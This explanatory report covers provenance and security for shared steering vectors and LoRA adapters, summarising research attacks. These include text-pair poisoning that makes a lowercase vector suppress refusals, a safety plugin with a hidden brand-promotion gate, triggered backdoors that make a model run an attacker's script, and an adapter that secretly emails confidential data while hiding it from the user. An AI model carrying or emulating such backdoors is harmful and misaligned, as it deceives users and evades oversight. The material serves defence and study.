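# Provenance and release controls for steering vectors and model patches

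## What steering vectors, adapters and model patches are and how they are shared

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the words so far. Meta, Google, Alibaba and other companies publish all the numbers that make up some of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change those models. Retraining a whole model is expensive, so people often use a model patch instead, which is a small separate file that alters the behaviour of the unmodified model (the base model). A patch can make a model answer in Spanish, for example, or turn it into a classifier for suspicious messages. People share patches much as they share browser extensions, by uploading files for strangers to download, and often nobody carefully checks what a patch does in between.

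### Layers, activations and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer uses a token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list.

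Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and they differ for every input. Weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply the activations. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A patch can change the weights, or it can leave them unchanged and change the activations while the model runs.

### Steering vectors, and the running example

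A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the activations at a chosen layer. The usual way to make one starts from pairs of texts that differ in a single respect. The maker runs both sets through the model, records the activations at the chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean of h(x⁺) − mean of h(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is a text with the wanted trait, x⁻ is its partner without it, and h(x) is the activation at that layer for the last token of the text. Whatever the two sets share, such as their topics, mostly cancels out. What remains points from "without the trait" towards "with the trait". To apply the vector, software multiplies it by a number α, the steering strength, and adds it:

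h′ = h + αv

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, built a vector of this kind that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in lowercase. One text in each pair was a prompt that ended with an instruction to reply in lowercase letters, and its partner was the same prompt without the instruction. The subtraction captures what the instruction does to the model's internal state, and the vector reproduces that effect when the instruction is absent. This honest version of their vector is the running example:

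| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Declared behaviour | Answers in lowercase |
| Source texts | 20 pairs, with and without the lowercase instruction |
| Layer | 18 |
| Steering strength | 2 |
| Token positions | The prompt only, not the tokens the model generates |
| Numerical precision | bfloat16, a 16-bit number format |
| Size | 4,096 numbers, or 8 KiB at 16 bits each |

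On 100 harmless prompts, 83% of the steered answers passed an automatic check for lowercase. The patch is a useful example because it is dull and nobody would expect it to have anything to do with safety.

### Adapters

An adapter changes weights. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA training leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The patched matrix is

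W′ = W + BA

In practice, software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor calculated from the adapter's configuration file. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) gives this factor as α/r or α/√r, depending on the configuration. (This α is a training setting unrelated to steering strength.) An adapter is therefore incomplete without its configuration file, even if B and A are intact.

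The saving is easy to work out. A square attention matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. Adapters commonly cover seven matrices in every layer:

- Two attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 need 262,144 numbers.
- Two smaller attention matrices of 4,096 by 1,024 need 163,840.
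- Three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 need 884,736.

That makes 1,310,720 numbers per layer and 41,943,040 over 32 layers, roughly half a percent of the model. At 32 bits each, they take up exactly 160 MiB. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) took a census of public adapters and found that the median rank was 16 and that the median file for base models of this size was also 160 MiB.

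Software can run an adapter in two ways. It can keep BA separate from W and add their results for each token, which takes a little extra computation but lets many adapters share one copy of the base model. Or it can merge the adapter by adding BA into W once, before the model runs. Merging avoids the extra computation, but that copy of the model then serves only one adapter. It also leaves no small adapter file to examine as evidence, only a full-size model that differs from the published one.

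### Direct weight edits and conditional edits

A direct weight edit is the general case, W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW need not factor into two thin matrices. It may change one matrix or all of them. An edit to a single square attention matrix, stored in full at 16 bits, takes 32 MiB. An edit to all 224 matrices in the example above would take about 14 GB, so some developers compress the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base before they store or serve it. Kliukovkin treats these compressed differences as another way to serve variants of a shared base model.

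A conditional activation edit is a steering vector with a switch:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

The gate g(h) takes the current activations and returns 1 or 0, so the vector is applied only to some inputs. A more complex gate chooses between two vectors. Developers can have ordinary commercial reasons to use a gate. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a 2024 post from an interpretability company, gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer.

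A gate makes a patch harder to review. A plain steering vector is a list of numbers, and a short table can describe how to use it. A gate also requires running a threshold test or a small neural network inside the serving process, and some file formats can carry the code for this. Testing is harder too, because if the gate stays shut on every test prompt, the tests don't show what happens when it opens.

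### Why the same file behaves differently elsewhere

These files have an effect only when applied to a base model, and changing the file, the base model or the settings can change the result.

The base model matters most, and names don't reliably identify it. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one loads into the other without an error. Aharon and colleagues found a public adapter offered for Llama-3.1 that its maker had trained on Llama-3. It changed the model's output visibly but meaninglessly. When they merged a set of adapters that included it, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 21.7 percentage points. Under their audit, which excluded it, the score fell by 9.2 points, and they attribute essentially all of the difference to that one adapter.

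They then sampled 80 public adapters and checked whether each had a matching base model and made a change of non-trivial size. Six passed both checks, but this low figure overstates the problem because the failures include adapters that work properly on the model they were trained on. The result is still a reason to be cautious about labels. For a different family, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two of four candidate adapters declared version 0.1 or 0.2 instead.

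Layer and strength are specific to the model too. A vector from layer 18 describes a difference in that layer's activations and may not mean anything at layer 10. Aidakhmetov and colleagues picked their layers by trying several. When they used the same method on Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, at layer 14 and strength 4, only 14% of answers were in lowercase. Strength multiplies the vector, so its effect also depends on the vector's length. If a tool first rescales the vector to length one, a strength of 2 is a different intervention.

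People forget token positions more easily. The lowercase vector works at strength 2 when software adds it only while the model reads the prompt. Adding it at every generated token as well, at the same strength, made the model fall into repetitive loops. The researchers had to lower the strength to 1.75, and at that strength 62% of answers were in lowercase.

Numerical precision has a subtler effect. The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so a very small change can disappear in rounding. One "code" adapter that Aharon and colleagues examined had a total size of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four that passed their audit, and its effect was within floating-point noise. Many users also run quantised copies of a model, which store each weight in eight bits or fewer to save memory. Activations in these copies differ slightly from those in the original.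 Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, so their figures don't establish how the lowercase vector behaves on a 4-bit copy.

### The refusal direction and the attack success rate

Chat models learn during training to decline harmful requests. The refusal direction is the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests and largely governs whether the model refuses. Researchers estimate it the same way they make a steering vector:

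r = mean of h(harmful prompts) − mean of h(harmless prompts)

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single such direction mediates refusal, and that removing it stops a model from refusing. Aidakhmetov and colleagues estimated the direction from 128 prompts of each kind and mostly use its negative, the anti-refusal direction, which suppresses refusal when added. They compare a patch with this direction using the cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between the honest lowercase vector and the anti-refusal direction is 0.007, so the two are almost unrelated, although both are encoded in the same 4,096 numbers and could have overlapped.

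The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. It is the standard measure in this field, but papers differ in how they score garbled output. Aidakhmetov and colleagues count the harmful prompts that the model answers, as judged by a majority vote of three other language models. They told these judges to mark looping or incoherent answers as safe, which lowers the rate. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies an adapter that labels messages as malicious or benign, and counts the malicious messages that the adapter fails to label malicious when a secret phrase precedes them. This count includes answers that are neither label, so garbled output raises the rate.

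Even with the clean lowercase vector, the model answered about 4% of harmful prompts, so an attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for a clean patch.

### Where people get patches

Most sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Lelle calls adapters the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned variants. Both Lelle and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put the number of adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands.

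*hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the same site, gives a finer breakdown of patches by the maker of the base model. It lists 94,320 adapters for Alibaba's Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's and 13,225 for Meta's. The total for all twenty makers in the table is about 226,000, of which at least 50,000 are for image generators. The table is undated but probably dates from around May 2026. This estimate comes from comparing its total for Qwen derivatives of all kinds, 134,553, with the 151,448 that Constellation Research quotes from Hugging Face's later report, which gives a growth rate of about 200 a day.

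The best dated count covers only adapters for seven popular base models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin found 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters for these models, of which 1,246 had no configuration file in the usual place. Downloads were very uneven, with 1% of the adapters receiving 30% of the previous month's total. Quality also varies. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* sought usable text adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 958 after dropping those with no licence information, shapes that did not fit the stated base model, or invalid numbers in the weights.

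Loading an adapter is easy. Setting one up with PEFT, Hugging Face's library, takes only two extra commands, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Some of the software that companies use to serve models to many users can also load adapters without a restart. Kliukovkin's survey of its documentation shows that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, can load and unload adapters while the service is running, and that NVIDIA's NIM checks for new ones at a set interval. KServe loads them only at start-up. Cloud companies also hold adapters for their customers. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes clusters in which each server keeps a stock of adapters in memory and fetches one when a request names it. In such a setup, a new patch can reach users without a restart or a new model release, so any check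 tied to model releases would miss it.

People can make and apply steering vectors with the Python libraries repeng and steering-vectors, and hobbyists post ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for Llama-3, Mixtral and other models. Aidakhmetov and colleagues surveyed these channels and describe the ecosystem as still small compared with model sharing.

The easiest way to use downloaded steering vectors is with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, which calls them control vectors. Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*, the manual page for the program's server, lists `--control-vector` to load a file, `--control-vector-scaled` to set its strength and `--control-vector-layer-range` to choose the layers. An example in the program's documentation, which Debian also distributes, applies a vector at strength 0.8 to layers 10 through 31 of a 4-bit Llama-3, rather than to one layer at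 strength 2. None of the three options confines the vector to the prompt, so someone who loads the lowercase vector this way at its published strength may well get the loops described above.

Commercial access to steering has shrunk. Goodfire launched Ember as the first hosted service of its kind, letting customers adjust a model's internal features through an online interface. Aidakhmetov and colleagues still list it as a paid service, but Goodfire announced in a notice on its site dated February 2026 that it had deprecated the interface. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party directory entry, the company is moving the work into a platform called Silico. Adapters have more commercial support. Amazon's SageMaker hosts them, and Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker.

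Ordinary software distribution has tools for checking that a download is the file its maker released. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed those exact bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about the file with that digest, such as a list of the texts and the base model used to make it.

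Users can verify published base weights by their digest, as Lelle notes, but steering vectors mostly lack this protection. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits eight steering libraries and distribution platforms, including repeng, steering-vectors and llama.cpp's control vectors, and reports that signatures and digest checks are absent. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who would ignore a full model from an unknown publisher are more willing to try an unknown adapter because trying one takes almost no effort, and that an attacker can exploit this willingness.

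## How a shared patch can be tampered with or made malicious

A shared patch can turn out harmful in three ways, and a check that stops one of them may do nothing about the others:

- Someone alters a good file after its maker has published it.
- The maker computes the file correctly, but from source texts or training examples that someone has poisoned.
- The maker builds the file to deceive, so that it does its advertised job and something else too.

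Someone could tamper with the lowercase vector by overwriting its 4,096 numbers on the download page, or by altering the 20 pairs of texts before the maker computes the vector from them. The maker could also publish a "lowercase" patch with a gate and a second vector inside it. If an honest maker signed the original, checking the signature exposes the overwritten file. It doesn't detect altered texts, because the maker would sign the resulting vector in good faith. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest maker, who can sign a malicious patch.

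Poisoning and deception can be the work of one person, since whoever doctors the texts may also publish the vector. In practice, they differ in whether an outsider who repeats the stated computation gets the same file. If the inputs were poisoned, the outsider does get the same file, so it appears to have passed a demanding test.

### A good file altered after publication

An attacker can alter a patch without breaking any software. Kaplan (2026) points out in *The Mole in the Model* that anyone who can write files on the machine where a model runs can replace its weights with a backdoored version. If the serving software allows it, they can instead load a malicious adapter on top of clean weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a topic. Someone who takes over a patch maker's account on a sharing site could replace the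 file for everyone who downloads it afterwards.

Comparing digests exposes such a change if the user got the correct digest from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. None of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues audited makes this comparison for the user. The eight are repeng, steering-vectors, llama.cpp's control vectors, pyreft, vLLM-Lens, EasySteer, rotalabs-steer and IBM's activation-steering.

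All eight tools in the audit let a steering plugin, once loaded, read and change the activations at any layer. None limits the size of the change or monitors the activations for anything abnormal. All except llama.cpp also give the plugin access to files on the computer.

Four of the tools (steering-vectors, pyreft, vLLM-Lens and EasySteer) can run code hidden in a file when they load it. The usual reason is pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Files in this format can contain instructions for the computer to execute. Yan and colleagues describe all four tools as pickle-based, although their table lists EasySteer's formats as GGUF and JSON. With a format like pickle, an attacker could take over the machine that loads the lowercase vector without changing any of the vector's numbers.

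An attacker could also tamper with a steering vector's settings. If the layer and strength are in a separate description, a digest of the vector file doesn't cover them. The attacker could change the recommended strength from 2 to a value at which the model behaves quite differently, and the digest would still match.

The audit establishes that these tools would not notice a swapped file. It does not establish that anyone has swapped one.

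### Poisoning the texts behind a steering vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues built a malicious counterpart to the lowercase vector in the running example to show that a vector can suppress a model's refusals even when its maker publishes everything that went into it.

The imagined attacker publishes a bundle containing the text pairs, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector was computed from the texts. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights, which anyone can get for an open model such as Llama. Before using the bundle, a careful user recomputes the vector from the texts, reads the texts to see whether they look natural, and tries the vector on harmless prompts to see whether it works as labeled.

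The subtraction that produces the vector relies on the shared prompt cancelling out, and the attack exploits this. The attacker changes a few words of the prompts, separately in each text, so the two sides no longer cancel exactly and each change leaves a small remainder. The attacker uses a search program to look for changes whose remainders add up in the anti-refusal direction, so the final vector pushes against refusal as well as producing the lowercase effect.

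To keep the changes inconspicuous, the researchers let the program alter at most five tokens in each text and barred it from changing the lowercase instruction. It had to choose replacements from a list of harmless English words that the model represents similarly to the originals. It typically changed 4 to 6% of the tokens, or about 120 across the 40 texts in a bundle. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "describe" for "write" and "concise" for "short", but a few were stranger, such as "receipt" for "recipe".

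They tested four behaviours (answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold formatting) on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of the eight model-behaviour pairs, they ran the attack three times from different random starting points. They then compared the poisoned vector with the unpoisoned one, at the same strength, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

The poisoned vectors had average attack success rates between 0.20 and 0.55. For seven of the eight pairs, the honest vector's rate was below 0.11. The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where poisoning raised the rate from 0.25 to 0.49. Across all eight pairs, the increases ranged from 19 to 51 percentage points.

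The lowercase vector for Llama produced the largest increase, from 0.04 to 0.55. It also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13, but even one standard deviation below the average, the rate would be about ten times the honest vector's. The rate also rose, from 0.06 to 0.40, when the researchers added the vector at strength 1.75 both while the model read the prompt and at every generated token.

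These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, who picks the recommended strength. The researchers chose whichever of 2, 3 and 4 gave the highest success rate while the bundle still looked plausible. They tested only models of up to eight billion parameters, and refusal was the only target. However, the attack needs little compute, as one run took about ten minutes on a single data-centre graphics card.

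### Why the buyer's three checks pass

An attacker can put harmful content in the texts used to compute a steering vector, then compute the vector correctly. Anyone who recomputes it will get exactly the published numbers. The certificate proves that the vector comes from those texts, but not that the texts are safe.

Reading the texts rarely reveals tampering. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to flag any text that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful control prompts, none of the 128 harmless prompts or 320 original texts, and 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those 17 came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the program had replaced "refrigerator" with words like "bartender". An attacker could run the same screen beforehand and discard whatever it flagged.

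Even if a stricter reviewer rejected every bundle containing a flagged text, 17 flags would lead to the rejection of at most 17 of the 24 poisoned bundles in the experiment, so at least seven would have passed. The researchers did not test human readers.

Comparing the two texts in each pair looks more promising than reading each text on its own. The attack changes each text separately, so a simple program that highlights differences should reveal mismatched words in the prompts. A reviewer could try this with almost no effort, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues don't test it, and an attacker might evade it by starting from pairs whose texts already differ in wording.

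The test on harmless prompts is misleading. The poisoned lowercase vector produced lowercase answers 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the clean one, so someone choosing between them would probably pick the poisoned one. In six of the eight pairs, the rate of the advertised behaviour differed by at most seven percentage points, and in the other two the poisoned vector did better. The poisoned vector's length was close to normal in seven pairs, so a check for unusually large values would have found little.

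Harmful prompts expose the difference, and a reviewer can also screen for it by computing the vector's cosine with the anti-refusal direction. The three checks include neither test, and someone who wants lowercase answers has no obvious reason to try harmful prompts.

### Poisoned training data in adapters

The same problem affects adapters, which are trained on examples. Lelle studied a message-labelling adapter built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A small fraction of poisoned training examples gave it a reliable backdoor, and it kept its accuracy on ordinary messages. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. An adapter trained on one RFC reference also responded to others, so a tester would not have to guess the exact phrase to trigger the backdoor.

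The maker of such an adapter may not know about the backdoor, because people often train on public datasets that nobody has fully checked. Kaplan cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Outsiders are also less able to check an adapter's inputs than a steering vector's. Recomputing the lowercase vector means running 40 short texts through a model, while recomputing an adapter means repeating its training, which requires the original data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveyed public adapters and found that about 89% either had unreleased training data or used existing public datasets. The figure combines the two groups, so it is only an upper limit on the share of adapters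 with unreleased training data.

### A safety plugin that promotes a brand

Yan and colleagues also built a deceptive plugin. It is advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more often, and it does. A gate inside the plugin applies a vector that strengthens refusal when a request is harmful, and a different vector when the user asks a neutral consumer question. The researchers trained this second vector to make the model mention a chosen brand, speak well of it and avoid its competitors.

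They tried six brands on five models, and compared the full plugin with no plugin and with each half on its own. These are the results for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Set-up | Consumer answers that mention Coca-Cola | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 26.7% | 84% |
| Refusal vector only | 28.9% | 98% |
| Brand vector only | 100.0% | 80% |
| Full plugin | 97.8% | 98% |

With the full plugin, a model refuses as many harmful requests as it does with a genuine refusal plugin, so a buyer who tests it for safety sees the promised improvement. The brand vector alone would be less convincing because it slightly reduces refusal.

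The paper's summary gives an attack success rate of "up to 97.8%", but its own table lists 100.0% for Nike on the same model, up from 48.9%. All the brand percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the researchers asked 45 questions per brand. If so, the two figures differ by only one answer.

The starting rates matter more, because the measure counts any mention of the brand and models mention famous brands anyway. The largest increase in the table is for Mercedes on Llama-3.1-8B, from 8.9% to 95.6%. The smallest is for Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B, from 53.3% to 71.1%. Among the Llama answers that mentioned Coca-Cola, the share with a positive tone also rose, from 41.7% to 95.5%.

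Testing with harmful prompts would have caught the poisoned lowercase vector, but it makes this plugin look good. To find the problem, a tester would have to ask the model ordinary shopping questions, such as ones about soft drinks, with and without the plugin and compare the answers. The difference would be easy to see, but few people would think to test a safety plugin this way.

### Adapters with hidden behaviour

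An attacker who controls an adapter's training can tie a hidden behaviour to a trigger without changing how the model otherwise behaves. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) studies an attacker who has one consumer graphics card and wants strangers to download the adapter.

In their most serious test, the researchers gave a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model access to a computer's command line and loaded a backdoored adapter. The adapter was designed to make the model fetch and run an attacker's script when asked to download and install a popular code editor. The researchers used a harmless script for the test. The strongest version of the adapter produced a working malicious command for 86 of 100 rewordings of the request and for none of 100 unrelated commands.

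Results for other targets were mixed. When the researchers tried to make the model send phishing emails, simple data poisoning worked up to 63% of the time, while the method that had done best on the command line failed. In a medical test, an adapter trained on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, recommended an invented drug in more than 92.5% of its answers to trigger prompts.

Thirty volunteers who compared answers from clean and backdoored models slightly preferred the backdoored ones, with quality scores of about 0.58, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The researchers tried three defences: examining the adapter's weights for unusual patterns, testing it with 600 phrases that resembled likely triggers, and training it further on clean data. None was reliable, though a tester who read every answer might well have noticed one adapter, which produced the attacker's text for 22 of the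 600 phrases. The backdoors still worked after further training for twice the original number of steps.

An attacker can also start from someone else's adapter. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the adapter's weights, configuration and task description, which a hub makes public. They query the adapter to generate substitute training data, then add a backdoor while preserving the adapter's normal function. They tested this on six public adapters, for tasks that included answering medical questions, hiding personal information and writing database queries.

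The attack's main improvement was in stealth. On four of the six, the backdoor activated without its trigger 50 to 70% less often than with earlier methods. Such accidental activation is one of the few ways someone who doesn't know the trigger could discover the backdoor. The attack begins with a good file, but the attacker can upload the result as a new adapter under a new name. The download's digest would then match the upload's, and the user would have no reason to compare the file with the original.

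Liu and colleagues looked at how far one attacker could spread a backdoor. They trained an adapter that contained only the backdoor, then merged it into existing adapters for different tasks without any further training. The backdoors they tried made the model comply with harmful requests, respond with hostility or refuse to help. Their recommended method gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

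| Task | Score with honest adapter | Score after adding backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Programming problems | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |

The base model without any adapter scored 70.4% on commonsense reasoning, so a user of the backdoored adapter would still see a 14-point gain. The backdoor lowered programming scores more, by almost ten points, but a user could notice this only by comparing the adapter with the clean version. The method was also less reliable on another model, Mistral-7B, where the commonsense version of the backdoor worked 72.6% of the time. A method that takes few resources and works unevenly may still be good enough for an attacker who can upload hundreds of files.

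Later attacks combine useful skills and hidden harm more effectively. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that handle several tasks but drop the model's refusals when a trigger appears. They report a 16% improvement in attack success over earlier adapter attacks. Image generators are also vulnerable. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents MasqLoRA, an adapter that learns from a few examples to link a trigger word to an image of the attacker's choice. The base model's weights stay unchanged, so checking their digest would not detect the attack.

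### The adapter that leaks data by email

Kaplan, of the security company Origin, wanted to know how little effort it takes to make a harmful adapter. He trained one for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on about 200 artificial examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the rest taught the model to react to confidential drug research.

The finished assistant can search, save notes and send email. When a researcher pastes in confidential data and asks for help with a report, the model first emails the data to an outside address that it learned in training. It then writes a normal, helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. It puts any reasoning about the transfer in a block of text that many chat programs hide. The email tool in the demonstration was a dummy, so no data was actually sent.

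Red Hat, a software company, reproduced the attack in September 2026. Its version used 270 training examples, 130 of them malicious, and took six and a half minutes to train on a desktop graphics card. The adapter was about 35 MB, which is consistent with storing its 8.8 million parameters at 32 bits each. Of the 140 harmless examples, 45 taught the model to send legitimate emails when a user asked, because an assistant that used its email tool only to steal data would soon attract attention.

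Red Hat published results for four prompts. The modified model leaked data on the two prompts containing confidential data, but not on a general question or a request to email a colleague. The unmodified base model leaked nothing. These results show that the attack works, but four prompts are far too few to estimate how often. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Origin makes software that monitors AI agents and Red Hat sells a platform for running models. Kaplan published his model, data generator and test code, so others can check the result.

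A reviewer who reads only the chat would pass this adapter because the visible answer is harmless. Recording every tool call would expose the problem, as long as at least one test prompt contained something that looked confidential.

### Known incidents

All of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers or companies. On advice from Hugging Face, Dong and colleagues searched the reports on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software, and found none about trojaned adapters. Kaplan searched for public evidence that any government supplies AI companies with a ready-made backdoor adapter and found none.

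This is only weak evidence that public patches are safe, and nobody can yet say how common malicious ones are. Huntr lists only what someone has noticed and reported, and Dong and colleagues published their paper in February 2025. Victims of a successful backdoor have little to report, and the steering tools in Yan and colleagues' audit don't log what a plugin does.

Kaplan's closest precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic random-number generator that the National Security Agency designed and the US standards agency approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between two of its published constants could predict its output. By Kaplan's account, in 2012 someone replaced one of these constants in Juniper's firewalls and gained a way to eavesdrop on their users. This closely resembles the case of a steering vector, because the change involved a few numbers that nobody could judge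 by looking at them, in a product that people already trusted.

### What each check could catch

In the table below, the entries with figures come from the experiments described above. The others follow from what each check examines.

| Check | Good file altered later | Poisoned inputs | Built to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the digest or signature with the maker's | Yes | No, the maker signs the poisoned result | No, the deceiver signs it |
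| Recompute the file from its stated inputs | Yes | No, the result matches | Yes, if the stated method could not produce the file |
| Read the inputs | No, they are unchanged | Rarely: an AI reviewer flagged 17 of 960 texts | Only if the maker publishes the real ones |
| Look for executable code in the file | If the change added code | No | If the hidden part needs code |
| Examine the numbers | Sometimes | Yes, for steering vectors that lean against refusal | Unreliable for adapters so far |
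| Try the advertised behaviour | Only if the change damaged it | No: 91% lowercase, against 83% for the honest vector | No |
| Try harmful prompts | If the change weakened refusal | Yes, for the lowercase vector: 55% answered, against 4% | No, for the brand plugin: refusals rose from 84% to 98% |
| Compare ordinary answers with and without the patch | Sometimes | Only if a prompt contains the trigger | Yes, for the brand plugin: 97.8% mentioned Coca-Cola, against 26.7% |
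| Record the model's actions in use | If the change causes a visible action | If the poisoning causes a visible action | Yes, for the email leak, at the moment it happens |

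## How an honest patch can weaken a model's safeguards

A patch can make a model easier to misuse even if its maker is honest, its source texts are clean and nobody else has altered the file. Its signature would be valid and the record of how the maker built it could be complete, but a user could not learn from either how the patched model will respond to a harmful request.

An honest patch can weaken a model's safeguards because the same few thousand numbers at each layer encode a request's topic, language and format, along with whatever leads the model to decline it. A patch meant to change one of these can also change the others.

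### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began by adding random steering vectors to a middle layer of several open models and giving the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models answered none of them. Another language model judged the answers and counted gibberish as safe.

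Across 1,000 random directions, Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of 4.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.8%. The added vectors were large, three quarters of the average length of Llama's own activations. Even so, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary quality check would have shown little wrong.

The paper's summary gives a range of 1 to 13%. Llama's rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception, but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm.

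The researchers also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into components people can often recognise as concepts. Developers use these features as ready-made steering vectors. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with them also made it answer harmful requests, at an average rate of 4.6%, and 817 of the 1,000 features got it to answer at least one. The most harmful feature, which represents verbs that express possibility, worked on 35 of the 100 requests. A feature that represents brand identity also broke the model's refusals through Goodfire's hosted service at the default settings.

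A feature that made the model comply with one category of harmful request often failed on others, so a short test can miss the problem. If a feature makes the model comply with five of the 100 requests, a reviewer who tries ten at random has a 58% chance of missing all five.

### Patches that do a useful job

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two vectors that a developer might want. One made models more willing to answer harmless questions, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. The JSON vector, much like the lowercase vector, was built from pairs of requests with and without a formatting instruction. Both worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

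The researchers then tested the models on the 400 harmful requests in another test set, HarmBench. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B answered 38.5% of them, up from 2%. This is not very surprising, since the vector is meant to reduce refusals. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 11.5%, up from none. This result matters more for the running example, because formatting has no obvious connection with safety.

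Both vectors also helped jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama-2 model, 95% with the compliance vector, and about 89% with the JSON vector. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by only four and six percentage points, or two and three extra answers in tests of 50 requests. *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning in the abstract listed by the ICML conference.

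An adapter made for an honest purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an adapter trained to let Qwen 2.5 32B detect when someone is steering it. With the adapter loaded and no steering applied, the model complied with 23% of 100 sampled harmful requests, compared with 1% without it. The adapter's training had included ordinary instruction data to limit side effects.

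### A vector that passes the ordinary checks

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce such refusals in four models with two to eight billion parameters. They designed the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests, and picked the steering strength that best separated the two kinds of request.

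These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a vector made by subtracting averages:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 84% | 92% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% | 48% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45% | 50% |
| Responds safely to plain harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Responds safely to harmful requests inside a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

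The fall in general knowledge was not statistically significant. A developer who ran only the first four tests would probably release this vector. In the last test, which combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak texts, the vector roughly halved the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

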